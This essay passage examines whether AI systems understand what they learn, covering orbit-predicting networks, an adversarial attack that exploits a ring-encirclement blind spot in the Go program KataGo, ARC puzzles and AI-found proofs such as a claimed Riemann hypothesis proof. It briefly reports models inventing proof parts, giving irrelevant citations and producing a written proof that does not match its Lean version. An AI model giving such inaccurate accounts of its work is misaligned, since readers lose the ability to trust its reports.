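People's mental maps can be impossible too. Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found in 1978 that people tend to place San Diego west of Reno, because California is west of Nevada, but San Diego is further east. In 2017 William Warren and colleagues let people explore a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that moved them to another part of it and turned them round. People learned to find their way, but the shortcuts they later took didn't fit any consistent flat map, and they mostly didn't notice anything wrong. Having an impossible map therefore doesn't set networks apart from people, although people can check a real map when they get lost.

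### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them.

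Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict planets' orbits would also learn the Newtonian forces behind them. They trained it to predict each planet's next position in 10 million simulated solar systems. For new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points badly.

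They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of its predictions gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and applied the same search to its predictions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

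The researchers designed the tests so that the network didn't have to work out a planet's mass from its path. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star, so the network couldn't infer it by watching the path. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter. In the larger test, they showed the network two true forces from each new system, which fixed the masses' contribution. The network still failed. This shows that it didn't readily turn what it had learned into forces, but it may still have learned something about how planets move.

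A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), found that the original network represented space poorly. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a network that can't measure distances accurately can't work out a force that depends on them.

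Liu and colleagues gave new networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise in training so that small errors didn't build up. What a network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, a probe could read the ellipse's shape from the network's activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only the last two, the reverse was true.

Two positions are enough because a planet with no force on it would repeat its last step exactly. The next position is therefore approximately

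next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms need no physics, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow it. Using more positions also improved its predictions, because noise in any one of them has less effect. The network that was more like Kepler therefore predicted better, and ordinary training did not push it to become more like Newton.

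Liu and colleagues call the second kind of network Newtonian, but their results don't fully justify the name. All their simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on position, and they probed for the force without checking that the network relied on it. An ellipse is also a real regularity with a short description, so a network that uses it has some understanding by Freeborn's definition. But that network would probably fail if a rocket fired its engine halfway through its orbit, while a network that tracked forces would at least have the right starting point.

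Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in the text language models are trained on, but they don't always apply it where it is relevant. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. These models are from 2025, and many people who can recite the law would also fail to recognise it in unlabelled numbers.

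### How people catch a ball

People are good at catching balls, but they don't do it with Newton's laws. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out a much simpler method. Suppose a player stands exactly where the ball will land. If the flight lasts T seconds and there is no air resistance, then after *t* seconds

- the ball's height is ½g*t*(T − *t*), where g is the acceleration due to gravity
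- its horizontal distance from the player is v(T − *t*), where v is its horizontal speed.

Dividing the height by the distance cancels T − *t* and leaves g*t*/2v. This ratio, the tangent of the angle at which the player looks up, therefore grows at a steady rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball will go over the player's head, and if its growth slows, the ball will land in front. A player can reach the right place by running so that the ratio keeps growing steadily, without estimating the ball's speed or where it will land. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed people catching balls in 1993 and found that they ran roughly this way.

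This rule works very well for catching a ball but is of little use for anything else. In 2005 Dennis Shaffer and Michael McBeath found that people, including experienced players, think a ball reaches its highest point much later than it does. A player watching an approaching ball has to keep raising their eyes after it has started to fall, so the ball still seems to be rising.

People's explicit beliefs can even lead them to act wrongly. In the early 1980s, Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to walk across a room and drop a ball onto a target without stopping. The ball keeps moving forward as it falls, so they needed to let go before reaching the target, but about half let go directly above it. These students had seen things fall all their lives, but had rarely had to predict where something they dropped while walking would land.

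Some psychologists think that people have a general model of physics that they can't put into words. In 2013 Peter Battaglia and colleagues showed people towers of blocks and asked whether they would fall. The answers were close to those of a computer simulation that used Newton's laws, with slight uncertainty about where each block was. This suggests that people run a rough simulation in their heads. But in 2020 Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found that people sometimes think two physical events are more likely to both happen than one of them is to happen. A single simulation couldn't give that answer, since each event happens in every run where both do. People probably use both simulation and simpler rules, much as Othello-GPT uses both a model of the board and shortcuts.

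### Go champions with a blind spot

Rare cases can expose a serious weakness even in a system that is far better than any person. Since 2016, programs have beaten the world's best players at Go, a game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. Their attacker eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

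The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. He used moves elsewhere on the board as a distraction, but said a human opponent would easily have spotted the danger.

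One suggested explanation is that the network estimates whether a group is safe by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information could keep going round, and the network would count the same escape routes more than once. If so, KataGo has a local rule that works for almost every shape in normal play, not a general understanding of when stones are surrounded.

KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design that can connect distant points on the board directly. Each defence helped against known attacks. But newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the developers' defence, 81% against the repeated training and 78% against the different design. Most of their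 successful attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

The network in the third defence doesn't have to pass information between neighbours, so its result counts against the idea that this is the whole problem. The programs' training includes few such rings, because they learn mainly by playing against themselves and strong players rarely build them. But the second defence supplied many examples, and that wasn't enough either. The programs seem to learn to handle particular encirclements more easily than they learn the general principle.

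Top human players have blind spots too. Professionals considered an early corner invasion bad style and avoided it until Go programs showed that it was good. People may have worse blind spots that nobody has found, because no attacker can play millions of games against one person to look for them. Still, the principle that KataGo misapplied is one of the first that beginners learn, and they can apply it to a ring of stones.

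### Rules that happen to fit

The ARC puzzles raise the same problem on a small scale. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, so several rules may fit all of them, and some unintended rules will also happen to give the right answer to the test grid. In the 2025 study by Melanie Mitchell's group described earlier, o3 gave a wrong or unintended rule with its correct answers much more often than people did. Some of this difference may come from the format, because a model that receives colours as code numbers can find patterns in those numbers, while people see only the picture.

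Scores on the puzzles have risen quickly since then. Models scored a few per cent on the second edition of the test in early 2025, and in February 2026 Google reported 84.6% for a version of Gemini 3. A third edition, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The leading models scored below 1% at its launch, but developers have released much stronger models since.

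The games test a world model better in one respect, because the player can choose what to try. Yuan and Liu's two force laws look the same to someone who can only watch the object move in a circle, but someone who can move it and release it somewhere else can tell them apart. Most of the networks in these experiments learned from recordings of games, journeys and orbits that they couldn't influence, whereas a child can push a tower to find out whether it will fall.

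## What do proofs found by AI show about understanding?

A language model can define a haiku by repeating a textbook, but it can't have copied the first proof of a theorem. A proof sets out why a theorem must be true, so producing a new one should be good evidence of understanding. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of new proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. These proofs show that models can do far more with mathematical ideas than repeat them. They are weaker evidence that models can tell which ideas in a proof matter, or explain those ideas to people.

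### Proving a theorem and understanding it

The product of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 6. You can prove this by checking six cases, because only the first number's remainder after division by 6 matters: 0 × 1 × 2 = 0, 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 and 5 × 6 × 7 = 210. This proof is complete, but it doesn't show why the result holds. It holds because three consecutive numbers always include a multiple of 3 and at least one even number. Someone who sees this can extend the result without checking more cases. Four consecutive numbers include a multiple of 4, another even number and a multiple of 3, so their product is always a multiple of 24.

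In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that a mathematician's job is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases. Thurston believed that most people who disliked the proof didn't doubt it but wanted to understand why four colours are enough, which a long list of checked cases didn't explain.

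In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) build on Thurston's point. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas people can grasp, pass on and reuse. The two used to occur together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that AI can now produce logical proofs without intelligible ones. Their argument is about what people get from a proof, and it leaves open whether the model that found the proof grasped the ideas.

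### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It is about the zeta function, which for any number *s* greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have two parts and correspond to points on a plane. The hypothesis states that, apart from some zeros that are easy to find, every point where the function equals zero lies on one vertical line, where the first part of the number is ½. These zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their average spacing. For example, a standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number we count up to.

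Few mathematicians doubted the hypothesis. By 2021 David Platt and Tim Trudgian had checked about 12 trillion zeros by computer and found them all on the line. Mathematicians wanted a proof mainly because it might show why the zeros lie there. In a March interview quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

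On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided the model to the corresponding situation for the primes. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work took about six weeks.

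Alpöge singled out Claude's suggestion for the length of a chain of operations in the proof. The proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which limits how many solutions certain equations can have in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so there can be at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial has a fivefold zero at each solution, as (x − 3)⁵ has at 3, there can be at most 20. Repeated zeros show up when you differentiate the polynomial, but you can't differentiate a whole number, so the new proof needed a substitute. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, with each lift replacing one repetition. Claude suggested making the length of the chain the square root of the range of numbers involved,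 which means 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but added, "what else could it be?"

Gary Marcus thinks people have given the AI too much credit. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone, since it needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge's account partly supports this, since he chose the direction. But he admits he hasn't mastered the mathematics used in the later parts of the proof. He could describe some of them only by paraphrasing Claude's summaries, so if those parts required understanding, it can't have been his.

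Many other results involved much less guidance. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred at once, and most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The communities had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check, in which one of these programs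 went through 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results and found no errors. Such a checker can follow every step of the proof, yet nobody would say that it understands why the hypothesis is true, so understanding a proof must involve more than following its steps.

Claude also wrote the argument out in words, but this version was more than 250,000 pages long. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either more or less than ½. Alpöge decided not to publish the written version.

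Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original length. Wilkenfeld, who equates understanding with useful compression, might count this as progress. But removing repetition and unnecessary steps can shrink code enormously without producing a new idea. A better sign of understanding would be a short account of which steps are most important to the proof.

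Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in more traditional language. It derives the Riemann hypothesis mainly from one inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, which it doesn't prove. So mathematicians have part of an outline, but most of the difficult steps are still in the Lean code.

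Mathematicians haven't learned much else from the proof so far. On the day it was announced, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seemed to use the full power of several modern branches of number theory, and that digesting it would take time. Williams reported a few days later that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to tell whether its ideas would be useful elsewhere. Its ideas may still prove useful, since two weeks is a very short time to study a proof of this size, whether a person or an AI found it.

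### Proofs that people have understood

Alpöge announced two other results on the same day, with different collaborators and a lot of help from AI. They showed that fluids obeying the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Tao ranked the three proofs by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof came first and was readable, the Navier–Stokes proof had a clear overall strategy but still needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof came last. In September, Tao (2026) had learned some of the key ideas of an earlier AI-assisted proof about fluids in a phone call with one of its authors, Tristan Buckmaster. Ideas that can be explained over the phone are intelligible in Thurston's sense.

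Experts can sometimes understand a proof that an AI system found. In one case, a model from Anthropic found faster algorithms for several basic problems, including finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The two computer scientists who wrote up the proof stated on the first page that they hadn't come up with it. They removed unnecessary algebra, added missing citations and tried to make the argument readable for people outside the field. They also found a version of the algorithm that doesn't rely on random choices, as the model's did, and extended the proof to a problem that may be harder.

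This case is better evidence of understanding than the Riemann proof, although the result is less famous. If experts can take a clear idea out of a model's work and simplify it, the idea was already in that work. The model most likely used the idea to find the proof. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model does addition, but nobody has traced a model using an idea to find a proof.

Models could not find long proofs by trial and error alone. Lean can reject invalid steps, but most valid steps lead nowhere. With ten valid choices at each of 100 steps, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible routes, far too many to try. So a system that finds long proofs must have a good sense of which steps are promising. This sense resembles the feel for a theory that de Regt asks of scientists, and Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain looks like an example of it.

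### Human ideas or alien ones?

Some of these proofs look very strange to specialists. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She called the central construction "alien craziness". She complained that the paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and that nobody could read the paper without help from an AI.

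A bizarre construction may show that the model thinks differently from people, but bad writing can also make an ordinary idea look bizarre. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what one key component was supposed to achieve, the model put together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper. So a model could supply at least some of the missing explanation when an expert knew what to ask. Moshkovitz also suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

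Human proofs can look alien at first too. In 1978 Roger Apéry announced a proof that ζ(3), the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, can't be written as a fraction. Many in his audience didn't believe him, because they couldn't see where his formulas came from. Other mathematicians soon confirmed the formulas, and within about a year Frits Beukers found a short and much more natural proof.

Other AI results rest on familiar ideas. The Navier–Stokes proof that Tao ranked second follows a route experts had expected to work. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), complained that Claude had found some examples by exploiting the work of Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun, and that somebody had to reverse-engineer the examples to discover this.

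The idea behind the faster algorithms from Anthropic's model wasn't entirely new either. One of the two computer scientists who wrote up the proof recognised the approach, having tried it on a few examples years earlier with a PhD student, Shyan Akmal, and failed. Akmal's notes had not been touched since 2023 and the model probably never saw them, so it seems to have independently reached the same idea from the same published research.

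Specialists' reactions therefore only partly support Mitchell's description of AI as an alien intelligence. They also reveal less about how models think than they seem to, because a model trained on human mathematics will tend to produce arguments in human terms. An argument can look human even if the search that found it was unlike a person's.

### Knowing what matters

These models explain their own proofs badly, which is one reason not to credit them with a mathematician's understanding. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the citations in the Unique Games paper were often irrelevant and confusing. The model that found the faster algorithms invented parts of its proof that it could have cited, and the 250,000-page write-up of the Riemann proof spelled out even trivial points. Someone who understands a proof should be able to say which few steps make it work and which are routine.

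Training may be part of the cause. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but it is much harder to check whether a write-up picks out the important steps, so developers can't reward good write-ups as easily. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because finding a long proof also requires judgement about which intermediate results are worth proving. The models may use this judgement when they search for a proof but not when they write it up.

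People can also prove theorems faster than they spread understanding. In the 1970s Thurston proved so much about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He came to think that he had given them answers when they wanted understanding, and in his later work on geometry he put much more effort into explaining how he thought. But according to De Toffoli and Duede, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn used that later work in 1993 as an example of a great insight whose incomplete proofs could hold others back.

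Tao (2026) worried in early September that AI would repeat the first of these problems on a larger scale. He warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Five days later, OpenAI announced a solution with a Lean proof and a written one. Torres reports that Alexander Bastounis and colleagues later found that the two don't correspond. A mathematician who reads the written proof for its ideas may therefore be studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

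Mathematicians also have to judge which problems are worth solving. De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians develop new concepts, ask new questions and connect separate areas, as well as answering existing questions. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and the Navier–Stokes problem, so a model's proof of one of them doesn't show whether the model can come up with an equally good question.

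### What sceptics can still argue

These results refute the claim that language models can only recite or loosely rearrange what people have written. Aaronson (2026) made fun of this claim in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, which alludes to a well-known 2021 paper that summed up the view by calling the models "stochastic parrots". The results also refute the prediction that AI will never discover anything new, which Masley attributes to people who deny that AI can think. A sceptic can still say that the models only recombine known ideas, but then has to explain why the same description doesn't fit much of the best human mathematics.

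The worry about potemkins is weaker for mathematics than for haiku, but it doesn't go away. A long proof uses the same concepts repeatedly, and Lean rejects the proof if one use is wrong. But a published proof leaves out the failed attempts. A model could misuse a concept many times before producing a correct proof, so the proof doesn't show how reliably the model applies its concepts when nothing checks its work.

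Sceptics can also argue that skill in mathematics doesn't carry over to other tasks. Williams points out that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs don't show whether that is so, and they don't rebut Bender and Koller's octopus argument in general. Nobody has ever seen or touched the number 7, so a system trained on text may be at little disadvantage in learning what it means, but the system could still be at a disadvantage with physical things such as bears and plastic bags.

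Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Searle's argument, because he never claimed there was a limit to what a program could achieve. He could say that Claude found the proof by handling symbols according to their form, as Lean did when it checked the proof. Claude had to find the steps while Lean only had to follow them, and that difference may matter more than Searle allows. But a proof of 17 million lines won't persuade anyone who thinks symbols mean nothing to a machine.
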